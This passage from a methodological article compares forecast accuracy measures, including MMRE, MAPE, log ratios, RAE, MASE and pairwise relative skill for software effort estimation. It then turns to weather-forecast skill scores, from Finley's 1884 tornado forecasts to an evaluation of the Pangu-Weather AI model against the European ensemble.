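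They also examine pred(25), the share of estimates within 25% of the actual value. They call it a measure of kurtosis, meaning how peaked the distribution of *z* is, but it clearly depends on the spread as well. In their example, *z* is normally distributed around 1 and the MMRE is 0.5, and they calculate that 46% of the estimates should be within 25%. They use a standard deviation of 0.40, but it should be 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, because the average distance from the centre of a normal distribution is about 0.8 standard deviations. The correct share is 31%.

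Kitchenham and colleagues then fitted three regressions to the full Desharnais data set of 81 projects, using only size to estimate effort. Ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, median regression minimizes absolute errors, and log regression minimizes squared errors after converting effort and size to logarithms.

| Regression | MMRE | pred(25) | Median of *z* | Geometric mean of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
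| Ordinary | 0.697 | 42% | 1.045 | 1.166 |
| Median | 0.652 | 42% | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Log | 0.599 | 31% | 0.904 | 1.000 |

Log regression had the best MMRE of the three and the worst pred(25). A paired test on the relative errors also favoured it (p < 0.01), but one on the absolute errors found no significant difference between any of the regressions. Log regression was the most prone to underestimate, with half of its estimates below about 90% of the actual effort, so its good MMRE may come from low estimates rather than better forecasting. All these figures measure how well the regressions fit the projects they were fitted to, and could be different on new projects.

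In *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, Jørgensen gives an example in which MMRE produces a ranking few managers would accept. An estimate of 1,000 hours has a relative error of 67% if the project takes 3,000 hours and 69% if it takes 590. By MMRE, the estimate is slightly better when the project overruns by 2,000 hours than when it finishes 410 hours early.

Kitchenham and colleagues suggest dividing the error by the estimate instead, because a manager planning a project knows the estimate and wants a range around it. This only reverses the bias, so underestimates get the heavier penalty.

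Many researchers also judged methods by fixed thresholds, such as an MMRE of at most 0.25 and a pred(25) of at least 75%. Jørgensen looked up the source usually cited for such values and found no studies supporting them, only statements that most researchers considered them acceptable.

### Simulated projects

In a simulation, researchers create the projects themselves and therefore know which model is right. Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003) found in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* that the MMRE does not always select the best model. The 2002 working paper of the same title made a stronger claim, that the MMRE "does not select the best model" and that the conclusions of the past 15 to 25 years were unreliable. "Not always" is easier to defend, since MMRE and MAE often agree, as they did on the three versions of analogy in the Desharnais data.

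The size of the bias can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose a project's effort has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 hours and a sigma of 0.6, so about two thirds of such projects take between 550 and 1,820 hours. If many projects like this one are carried out, four fixed forecasts will have the following errors:

| Forecast | MMRE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 hours (the mean) | 67% | 565 hours |
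| 1,000 hours (the median) | 54% | 540 hours |
| 698 hours | 45% | 607 hours |
| 500 hours | 50% | 726 hours |

Forecasting half the correct median gives a better MMRE than forecasting the median itself, even though the average miss is a third larger. A forecast of 698 hours gives the lowest possible MMRE. Because short projects count for more in the MMRE, the forecast that minimizes it is the median after weighting each project by 1/actual. For a lognormal distribution, this weighted median is the ordinary median times *e* to the power of −sigma², or 37% of the ordinary median when sigma is 1.

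Replacing the MMRE with SA would still leave studies relying on a single sample. In *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd simulated the usual way of comparing a regression with a machine-learning model. Researchers take one set of projects, repeatedly fit the models on some of them and test on the rest, and compare the results by one measure of accuracy. The simulation suggested that this procedure is itself unreliable, which may be why studies disagree about the best method.

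Percentage errors can also mislead outside software, where the MMRE is known as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares the MAPE with a measure that gives more weight to errors in large areas. In the starting scenario, every area's prediction is off by 2%, and the weighted measure is 11.08. If errors shrink from there in every area except the smallest, where they grow, the MAPE rises to 2.5% but the weighted measure falls to 2.9. If errors instead generally shrink but grow a lot in the largest area, the MAPE falls slightly, to 1.97%, while the weighted measure rises to 18.19. The two measures therefore rank the three scenarios in opposite orders. The scenarios are constructed, and the weighted measure has no intuitive interpretation, according to the paper.

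### The logarithm of forecast over actual

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, notes that the MAPE is the most widely used accuracy measure in businesses, despite its bias towards low forecasts. The proposed replacement is the logarithm of the accuracy ratio:

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}\right)$$

The log ratio is the natural logarithm of Kitchenham's *z*, the forecast divided by the actual time. If a task takes 100 hours, a forecast of 200 has a log ratio of 0.69 and a forecast of 50 has one of −0.69, so doubling and halving count equally, whereas their relative errors are 100% and 50%. For the lognormal project above, the correct median now ranks first, with a root mean square log ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the mean, 0.70 for 698 hours and 0.92 for 500 hours.

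Tofallis recommends the log ratio especially when errors grow with the size of the outcome. On simulated data of this kind, it was far better than the MAPE at selecting the right model. Tofallis also proves that a regression that minimizes the squared log ratios predicts the geometric mean. The Desharnais results illustrate this, since the log regression is the one whose *z* has a geometric mean of exactly 1.

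Using the log ratio changes how much each miss counts. In the worked example with five projects, the model forecast 15 days for a project that took 10 and 120 days for one that took 180. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of 1.5, so their log errors are the same size. In days, the second miss is 12 times as large and makes up two thirds of the model's total absolute error. A company that pays for each day of overrun would care mostly about the second miss.

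The measure has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether a method beats guessing, but a researcher can turn it into a skill score. In the example, the model's average absolute log error is 0.31 and that of random guessing is 1.38, so the skill score is 1 − 0.31/1.38, or 77%, almost the same as the SA of 76%. The log ratio is undefined if a forecast or an outcome is zero. It also favors forecasts near the geometric mean, which, like the median, is usually too low for budgets that add up many forecasts.

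### Errors relative to a random walk

Economists have long compared forecasts with the random walk, which repeats the latest value. Theil's U2, named after the economist Henri Theil, divides the root mean square error of a method by that of the random walk:

$$U_2 = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t (\text{forecast}_t - \text{actual}_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\text{random walk}_t - \text{actual}_t)^2}}$$

A value below 1 means that the method did better than the random walk, and 1 − U2 is a skill score. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error (RAE) as a simpler alternative. It compares the errors of one forecast at a time:

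$$\text{RAE} = \frac{|\text{forecast} - \text{actual}|}{|\text{random walk} - \text{actual}|}$$

If a method forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the outcome is 115, the RAE is 5/10, or 0.5. Armstrong and Collopy argued that practitioners would understand the RAE more easily than U2, which only 2% of experts in a survey had preferred. Other researchers disputed this, and Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *A Commentary on Error Measures* (1992), repeated that U2 is not easy to communicate.

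They tested the RAE and other measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 1982. They split each group into five subsamples and used each measure to rank 11 forecasting methods in each annual subsample and 13 in each quarterly one. They then checked whether a measure gave similar rankings in different subsamples, which they called reliability. They also averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus and compared each measure's rankings with it. The table gives the rank correlations.

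| Measure | Reliability, one year ahead | Reliability, one quarter ahead | Average reliability, four tests | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Median percentage error | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of the RAE | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Median of the RAE | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
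| Share of forecasts better than the random walk | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The root mean square error did worst, largely because it depends on units. Armstrong and Collopy cite Chatfield's earlier finding that five of the competition's 1,001 series dominated the rankings by this measure. The evidence for relative errors is more mixed than the averages suggest, because they were much more reliable than the MAPE on annual series one year ahead but less reliable on quarterly series. The share of forecasts that beat the random walk was the most reliable measure, but its agreement with the consensus was low, probably because it ignores the size of the errors.

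Armstrong and Collopy also estimated how many series each measure needs to be as reliable as that share is on 18 series. Their estimates were 18 for the geometric mean of the RAE, 49 for the MAPE and 170 for the root mean square error. These estimates are doubtful because the significance formula behind them requires the number of ranked items, which is 11 (the forecasting methods) rather than 18 (the series).

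The measures agreed better when there were more data. The average correlation between the rankings they produced was 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with 90. The choice of measure therefore matters most in small studies, and software studies are usually small.

Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean of the RAE for tuning a method. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median of the RAE if there are few series and the median percentage error otherwise. They did not recommend relative errors for business decisions, because reducing an error from 40 to 20 improves the RAE by the same factor as reducing it from 10 to 5.

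Another weakness of the RAE is that the ratio becomes enormous when the random walk is almost exactly right, or infinite if the random walk makes no error. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced all values below 0.01 with 0.01 and all values above 10 with 10.

### Scaled errors

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler found that many earlier measures break down in common situations, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the new standard. It divides the method's MAE on *n* new values by the MAE of the random walk on the *T* values of the training data:

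$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\text{forecast}_i - \text{actual}_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by the average absolute error of random-walk forecasts over the training data, so one random-walk forecast with no error can't make the divisor zero. The MASE also works when some outcomes are zero, as with products that don't sell every month. It is undefined only if all the values in the training data are the same.

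1 − MASE looks like a skill score, but the two errors come from different periods. A MASE of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a method did as well as the random walk on the new data. Take again the team whose past tasks took 2, 4 and 6 days, whose next three took 12, 14 and 16, and whose forecaster missed the new tasks by 4 days on average:

| Random-walk forecast | MAE of the random walk | 1 − forecaster's MAE / random walk's MAE |
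|---|---|---|
| On the past tasks, as in the MASE | 2 days | −100% |
| On the new tasks, repeating the latest value each time | 3.3 days | −20% |
| On the new tasks, repeating the last past value (6 days) for all three | 8 days | 50% |

If the forecaster had to estimate all three new tasks in advance, the last row is the fairest comparison. The MASE is much worse because it compares the forecasts with a random walk that predicted only one task ahead, in a period when the tasks changed little. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't prove that forecasts made far ahead are bad.

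Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports the MASE for a different reason. Unlike various other measures, the MASE fits the assumptions of the Diebold-Mariano test, a common test introduced in 1995 that checks whether two methods differ in average loss. The MASE divides every error within a series by the same number, so scaling doesn't change the comparison. The RAE uses a new divisor for each forecast, and if that divisor can come arbitrarily close to zero, the ordinary average of the RAE may never converge to a fixed value, however many forecasts it includes.

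The MASE also needs a time order, which many sets of software projects don't have. The five projects in the worked example took 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180 days. In this order, neighbouring projects differ by 42.5 days on average, and dividing the model's MAE of 18 days by this gives 0.42. In the order 30, 180, 10, 60, 20, the average difference is 102.5 days and the result is 0.18. (A real MASE would use separate training projects, but the problem would be the same.) The average difference over all possible orders is 76 days, which equals the MAE of random guessing because every pair of projects is then equally likely to be neighbours. Random guessing is therefore equivalent to the random walk when the order contains no information.

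Dividing the MAE by the mean of the actual values also removes the units, and it doesn't require data in time order. In the example, this gives 18/60, or 0.30. When all outcomes are positive, their mean equals the MAE of always forecasting zero, so this ratio compares the model with a very weak baseline.

### Averaging over projects

A model that doubles the baseline's error on one project and halves it on another has an average skill score of −25%. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) uses the same two ratios to argue against the MASE. Across several series, the MASE is an arithmetic mean of error ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts in each series. The ratios 2 and ½ average 1.25, which suggests that the baseline is better.

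If the model becomes the baseline instead, the ratios are ½ and 2, and their arithmetic mean is again 1.25. Each method then appears to be 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both cases.

Inverting every ratio also inverts their geometric mean, so the ranking of two methods can't depend on which one serves as the baseline. Davydenko and Fildes therefore compute each method's MAE within a series, divide it by the baseline's MAE, and take a weighted geometric mean over the *m* series:

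$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{baseline MAE}_i}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of forecasts in series *i*. The same procedure works for SA, since the error ratio is 1 minus the SA. In the three recalculated studies, the standard analogy methods scored −17%, 49.5% and 45.4%. These scores have an arithmetic mean of 26%. The corresponding ratios are 1.17, 0.505 and 0.546, with a geometric mean of 0.69, which gives an average SA of 31%.

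The argument for the geometric mean is strong for ranking methods but weaker for costs. In both rows below, the model's error is twice the baseline's on the first project and half the baseline's on the second, so the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 and the geometric mean is 1.

| Baseline's errors | Model's errors | Baseline's total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 hours | 200 and 50 hours | 200 hours | 250 hours |
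| 50 and 200 hours | 100 and 100 hours | 250 hours | 200 hours |

A company that pays for each hour missed would prefer the baseline in the first case and the model in the second. It can't determine this from either average, so it should add up the hours missed. Researchers can't add up errors across data sets with different units, so the geometric mean of the ratios is the better summary for them.

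Extreme values are another problem. Davydenko and Fildes studied 6,882 monthly sales figures for 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer, along with computer forecasts that experts had adjusted. Percentage errors often exceeded 100%, and they note that large percentages often arise because sales were low. Earlier studies had found that experts' adjustments improved the median percentage error but worsened the mean, which a few huge percentages could explain. The MASE has a similar weakness when a short series happens to have a small random-walk error.

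The geometric mean is sensitive to very small error ratios. If a model has twice the baseline's error on nine projects and a thousandth of it on the tenth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.94, so the model appears better than the baseline despite doing worse on nine of the ten projects. Raising the smallest ratio to 0.01, the lower limit that Armstrong and Collopy used, changes the mean to 1.18. A single ratio of zero makes the mean zero. Researchers should therefore check whether their conclusion holds without the most extreme project.

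A geometric mean of individual errors gives little weight to rare large misses. If a forecaster misses nine tasks by 1 day and one by 100 days, the geometric mean of the errors is 1.6 days, while the MAE is 10.9 days. Someone who misses every task by 5 days has a higher geometric mean but a lower MAE, both 5 days. Davydenko and Fildes object to the geometric mean of the RAE for this reason. In their example, two methods have the same mean squared error, but the one with occasional very large errors is favoured, with a relative score of 0.69. They say the measure can also mislead about absolute errors. This is true, but it doesn't happen in their example, where the favoured method also has an MAE about 20% lower. They recommend averaging the absolute errors within each series before taking the geometric mean, which keeps the rare large misses in the result.

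*A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* proposes another remedy, which is to divide the method's error by the sum of the method's and the baseline's errors. The result is always between 0 and 1. Error ratios of 2 and ½ become 2/3 and 1/3, which average ½. Converting this back to a ratio gives 1. No single forecast can dominate the average, but a disastrous miss counts hardly more than a bad one. In the paper's tests on synthetic and real data, the measure did as well as or better than others on selected criteria.

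### Forecasters who skip some cases

All these comparisons assume that every forecaster predicts the same set of outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups sent weekly forecasts of cases and deaths to shared collections called forecast hubs, and some groups left out countries or weeks. A group that forecasts only the easy countries and weeks will have a low average error even if it is no better than the rest.

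*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called pairwise relative skill. For every pair of models, an evaluator takes the cases that both forecast and divides one model's average error by the other's. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios. Dividing this by the relative skill of a chosen baseline gives a scaled version. Despite the name, lower values are better when the underlying measure is an error.

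Suppose two models and a baseline forecast an easy and a hard country, and model B skips the hard one:

| | Error, easy country | Error, hard country | Average error | Scaled relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 9 | – | 9 | 0.9 |
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1 |

Model B has by far the lowest average error, but model A was better on the only country that both forecast. The error ratios are 88/110 = 0.8 for A against the baseline, 9/10 for B against the baseline, and 8/9 for A against B. Counting each model's ratio to itself as 1, the geometric means are 0.89 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.12 for the baseline. Dividing each mean by the baseline's 1.12 gives the last column, where A ranks first.

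The method corrects for the difficulty of the missing cases but not for selective skipping. If model B left out the hard country because it would have done worse than the baseline there, its score of 0.9 still makes it look better than it is. Large numbers can also dominate the comparison of two models. When A is compared with the baseline, for example, the hard country accounts for ten elevenths of the error. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the models separately for each country. Bosse and colleagues advise including only models that cover at least half of the cases, so that any two models are likely to have cases in common. They also warn that significance tests may find differences too easily, because a model that does badly in one place on a given date may also do badly in others on that date. Averaging the scores for each date before testing reduces this problem.

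Software teams could use the same method for developers who each estimate only some of the tasks. Random guessing or the median of past tasks could serve as the baseline.

### The measures side by side

All of the measures below except the MAE are independent of units.

| Measure | Baseline | Depends on units | Typical failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | Yes | Adding hours to story points | Costs within one company |
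| MMRE or MAPE | None | No | Rewards low estimates; undefined for outcomes of zero | Describing relative errors, not ranking methods |
| Log of forecast over actual | None | No | Values of zero; totals that are too low | Outcomes whose errors grow with their size |
| SA | Random guessing among the tested cases | No | Weak baseline; sensitive to the spread of outcomes | Minimum standard for projects without a time order |
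| Theil's U2 | Random walk on the same cases | No | A few large errors dominate | A time series where large errors are especially costly |
| RAE, geometric mean | Random walk on the same cases | No | Errors of zero; hides rare large misses | Tuning a method on many time series |
| MASE | Random walk on the training data | No | No time order; short or flat history; long horizons | Time series, including those with zeros |
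| Geometric mean of MAE ratios | Any method | No | One ratio near zero; says little about total cost | Ranking methods over many data sets |
| Pairwise relative skill | The other models, then a chosen baseline | No | Selective skipping; too few shared cases | Forecasters who covered different cases |

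## Skill scores in weather forecasting

In March 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day, Finley declared each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next several hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and adds up three months of results:

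| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The totals agree with the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, which also counts 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes.

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% (28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803). Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

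### Removing the hits expected by chance

Gilbert proposed subtracting the successes a forecaster would have had by luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, and Finley forecast a tornado on 100. If he had placed those 100 forecasts at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 would have been hits.

The Heidke score applies this correction to both kinds of forecast. The number of correct forecasts expected by chance is

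$$\frac{100 \times 51 + 2{,}703 \times 2{,}752}{2{,}803} \approx 2{,}655.6$$

and the score is the general skill score with this number as the baseline:

$$\frac{2{,}708 - 2{,}655.6}{2{,}803 - 2{,}655.6} = \frac{52.4}{147.4} \approx 0.36$$

The Heidke skill score is named after Heidke's 1926 paper, but the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had already derived it in 1888 for Finley's forecasts. Doolittle wrote that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value".

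CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by an Australian weather research centre, reads the result as a 36% improvement on random chance. That is correct for one kind of chance, but Finley's 95 errors look very different against other baselines:

| Baseline | Errors of the baseline | Finley's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Finley's own forecasts in random order (Heidke) | 147.4 | 36% |
| Random guessing, as in SA | 100.2 | 5% |
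| Never forecasting a tornado | 51 | −86% |

SA compares forecasts with random guesses drawn from the observed outcomes. These guesses include only about 51 tornadoes, so they produce fewer errors than Finley's 100 tornado forecasts would if placed at random. The Heidke score instead shuffles the forecaster's own forecasts, so a constant forecast always scores zero. Someone who never forecasts a tornado therefore scores 0% on the Heidke score, against Finley's 36%, but 49% on SA, against his 5%.

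The Heidke ranking seems to fit the purpose of tornado forecasting better. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others, so the forecasts were very informative. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, so the forecasts were worth issuing if a missed tornado does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. Nichols made a similar argument in 1890, noting that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast.

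By 1888, Finley's critics had proposed measures that gave the same forecasts scores of 0.14, 0.22, 0.36 and 0.52. In 1893, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen concluded that no single number could summarize the quality of forecasts. He called deriving one "almost as impossible as to estimate the value of a person" and recommended publishing the full table of forecasts and outcomes. This is still good advice for yes-or-no forecasts, since the table has only four numbers and readers can calculate any of the scores from it.

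### From chance to climatology and persistence

Few people who lack a forecast would guess at random. H. H. Clayton, who studied forecasts made at the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, argued in 1889 that everyone ought to know the climate where they live, and that forecasts are therefore valuable only when they are more accurate than predictions based on well-known facts about that climate.

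Random guessing is also too easy to beat for quantities such as temperature, since always forecasting the average scores 50% against it on squared error. JWGFVR says random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology and suggests climatology or persistence instead. The Heidke score is still used for forecasts in categories. The US Climate Prediction Center uses it for its outlooks, according to its *Skill Score Explanation*, although the same page gives the 30-year average as the usual standard for skill.

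Climatology and persistence can give very different scores, so forecasters need a rule for choosing between them. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argues for the most accurate naive method available, which may be a combination of the two. The reason is easiest to see with squared errors. Suppose that temperatures at a place have a stable average and a variance of σ², and that the latest observation has a correlation of *r* with the temperature to be forecast. The best combination forecasts *r* times the latest observation plus (1 − *r*) times the average. If today is 6 °C warmer than average and *r* is 0.5, it forecasts 3 °C above average. The mean squared errors are

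$$\text{climatology: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{persistence: } 2\sigma^2(1-r) \qquad \text{combination: } \sigma^2(1-r^2)$$

| Correlation *r* | Climatology | Persistence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The errors in the table are multiples of σ². Persistence beats climatology only when the correlation is above 0.5, and when there is no correlation, persistence is as bad as random guessing. The correlation normally falls further into the future, so persistence tends to be the better baseline for the next few hours and climatology for the next few weeks.

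Combining climatology and persistence is never worse than using either method alone, so the combination gives the lowest skill scores. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with a mean squared error of 0.6σ² has a skill score of 40% against climatology and 40% against persistence, but only 20% against the combination. ENSO–CLIPER, a statistical model for forecasting El Niño (a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific), is a baseline of this kind. It combines climatology, persistence and the recent trend, and its designers meant it to represent a forecast with no skill.

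The same rule would suit project estimation. Researchers could test several simple methods on past projects, such as the median or a regression on size, and use the most accurate one as the baseline for new projects. They should choose it before seeing the new outcomes, because picking whichever baseline happened to do best afterwards would bias the comparison against the model. A stronger baseline can change the conclusion, as the median did for Deep-SE.

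Skill scores also depend on the data used for the baseline. Clayton objected that Gilbert's correction used the frequency of events during the forecast period instead of in earlier years. Murphy, in his history of the Finley affair, agrees that this understates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for recognizing that a period will be unusual. SA has the same problem when projects change over time.

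Random baselines remain useful where forecasters have no obvious threshold for a good score. The Fractions Skill Score for rainfall maps compares the share of wet squares around each point in the forecast with the share in the observations. Forecasters commonly call a map useful if its score exceeds (1 + *f*)/2, where *f* is the overall share of wet squares. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) shows that the derivation of this threshold mixes two different reference forecasts, so the threshold has no clear meaning. The paper instead calculates the score of a random forecast. If 10% of squares are wet, the usual threshold is 0.55, but a random map scores only 0.10 when forecasters compare single squares. A map that scores 0.40 would miss the usual threshold even though it is much better than random. The random score rises with the size of the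 neighbourhood, so a fixed threshold can also be too lenient for large neighbourhoods.

### Pooling places with different climates

A forecaster can appear skilful merely because some places are wetter or warmer than others. If it rains on 90 of 100 days at one station and on 10 of 100 at another, a forecaster who says "rain" every day at the wet station and "dry" every day at the dry one will be right 90% of the time.

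| | Forecasts | Correct | Correct by chance | Heidke score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet station | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Dry station | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Both stations pooled | 200 | 180 | 100 | 0.80 |

At each station the forecaster has no skill. In the pooled data, half of the forecasts are for rain and it rains on half of the days, so chance accounts for only 100 correct forecasts. The other 80 come from knowing which station is wetter, which is common knowledge among residents.

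Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this effect by simulating 40,000 days of weather on each of two islands. They drew each day's forecasts at random from the island's own climate, with no connection to that day's weather, and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. Three widely used scores were zero when the islands had the same climate, and all three rose as the difference between the islands' average temperatures grew.

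One of these was the equitable threat score, a modern name for Gilbert's measure of 1884. It is the number of hits as a share of the occasions when the event was forecast or observed, after removing the hits expected by chance. In a second experiment, forecasts on one island were again worthless, while those on the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes. The event was a temperature above 2, which occurred on about 2% of days on the first island. When the second island's temperatures varied little, the event was about as rare there, and the pooled score was 0.19, near the midpoint of the islands' separate scores of 0 and 0.42. When the second island's temperatures varied more, the event occurred there on 26% of days and the island's score rose to 0.53. The pooled score rose to 0.50, although half of the forecasts were still worthless, because the second island supplied more than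 98% of the hits and so almost completely determined the result.

Pooling locations with different rainfall can make the skill score of real forecasts much higher. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of United States forecasts for more than 5 mm of rain in a day. The pooled score was 0.415. When they grouped locations into six classes by how often this much rain fell and scored each class separately, the average was about 0.28.

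They suggest two remedies. Forecasters can score places with similar climates separately and then average the scores, as in the rainfall example, or define the event relative to the local climate, such as a temperature above the local median. Separate scores need enough data in every group, because a small group can produce an extreme score that distorts the average. Redefining the event changes what the score measures, so a good score for days colder than the local median won't help a farmer who needs to know about frost.

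They also recommend checking that a forecast based only on climatology scores zero before trusting any other score. Project researchers could do this by using the median of each project's own company or type as its forecast. Any skill this forecast shows comes from differences between the groups. In the earlier example of bug fixes and new features, the check would have shown that these differences produced the whole SA of 94%.

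### How far a skill score can be interpreted

No forecaster can be perfect, so Wheatcroft considers a fairer denominator, the gain of a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available observations. But nobody knows how well such a forecaster would score, so a skill score of 60% could be close to the limit for one kind of weather and far from it for another.

Wheatcroft nevertheless accepts that a skill score based on the MAE is easy to understand. A quiz in EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, shows how to convert such a score back into degrees. If the baseline misses by 2 degrees on average and the skill score is 25%, the forecaster's average miss is 0.5 degrees smaller. A 25% reduction in mean squared error is harder to picture, and it reduces the root mean square error by only 13%. SA is easier to interpret because it uses absolute errors.

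The ratio in a skill score also causes a bias in small samples. Wheatcroft imagines two equally good forecasters whose errors come from the same normal distribution, with one of them serving as the baseline. For *N* forecasts, the ratio of their mean squared errors has an expected value of *N*/(*N* − 2), so the expected skill score is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-2} = -\frac{2}{N-2}$$

The average skill score of forecasts that are no better than random guessing should be zero, but it is −25% for ten forecasts, −11% for 20 and −2% for 100. It is negative because the ratio of forecast error to baseline error can rise far above 1 when the baseline's random guesses happen to be accurate, but can't fall below zero when they are inaccurate.

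This bias is less serious for SA than these figures suggest. With absolute errors, the same example gives an expected score of about −6% for ten forecasts. Each forecaster in this example has an equal chance of coming out ahead, and the median skill score is exactly zero, so the bias does not make researchers too likely to find the baseline superior, contrary to Wheatcroft's warning. The bias matters mainly when researchers average skill scores over many small data sets. Taking the geometric mean of the error ratios removes it here, because each ratio is as likely as its inverse.

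Wheatcroft concludes that raw scores are often more informative than skill scores. That is reasonable for a single quantity in familiar units, but not for comparisons across different units.

### Why a skill score needs an interval

A skill score is an estimate from a limited number of forecasts, so another year of weather would give a different value. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) notes that forecasters rarely report this uncertainty. Many give only the p-value of a Diebold–Mariano test, which doesn't show how large the difference between two methods might be.

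One of their examples uses 116 quarters of US data on growth, inflation and interest rates to compare a statistical model whose parameters can change over time with a version whose parameters stay fixed. The flexible model had a skill score of 1.8% against the fixed one, with a 90% confidence interval from −14.4% to 18%. A significance test would show only that the difference was not significant, while the interval also shows that the data are compatible with the flexible model being considerably better or considerably worse.

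Weather forecasters face a further problem because they compare methods at many lead times (how far ahead the forecasts look). If they calculate a separate 90% interval for each of 31 lead times, about three of the intervals will miss the true value on average. If the intervals were independent, the chance that all 31 contained the true value would be 0.9³¹, or about 4%. Simultaneous confidence bands are wide enough to have a 90% chance of containing all the true values. The simplest kind, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted 10% error rate equally among the intervals. For 31 lead times, this makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide.

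Pohle and colleagues estimate the widths by bootstrapping. They resample blocks of consecutive forecasts because a model that does badly on Monday will often do badly on Tuesday, and treating the days as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A second kind of band accounts for the correlation between lead times and is slightly narrower than the Bonferroni band. In simulations, this second band was too narrow when errors persisted over time, so they recommend the Bonferroni band for time series.

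### An AI model against the European ensemble

One study applied the method to Pangu-Weather, an AI model that learned to forecast from historical weather data. The baseline was the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. It is far stronger than climatology or persistence, so a skill score of zero means that Pangu-Weather matches a leading operational system.

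Pangu-Weather gives a single value for each temperature, while the ensemble gives a range of possible values. The researchers therefore used EasyUQ, a statistical method that uses past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how uncertain each new forecast is. They compared temperature forecasts for 35,200 points in Europe throughout 2022, at 31 lead times up to 186 hours. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a probability distribution.

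| Lead time | Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Up to about 100 hours | Significantly better |
| About 100 to 150 hours | No significant difference |
| Beyond about 150 hours | Significantly worse |

A single average over all lead times would have hidden this reversal. The result also depends on how the researchers turned Pangu-Weather's forecasts into probabilities. When they instead ran the model many times with random noise added to its starting conditions, it was competitive with the ensemble only for the first 24 hours. The test covers one variable in one region and year, and it doesn't show how newer AI models would do, since Pangu-Weather dates from 2023.

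Pohle and colleagues also mapped the skill score at each of the 35,200 points, but they treat this map as exploratory. Their theory assumes far fewer scores than forecasts over time, and one year has far too few days for that.

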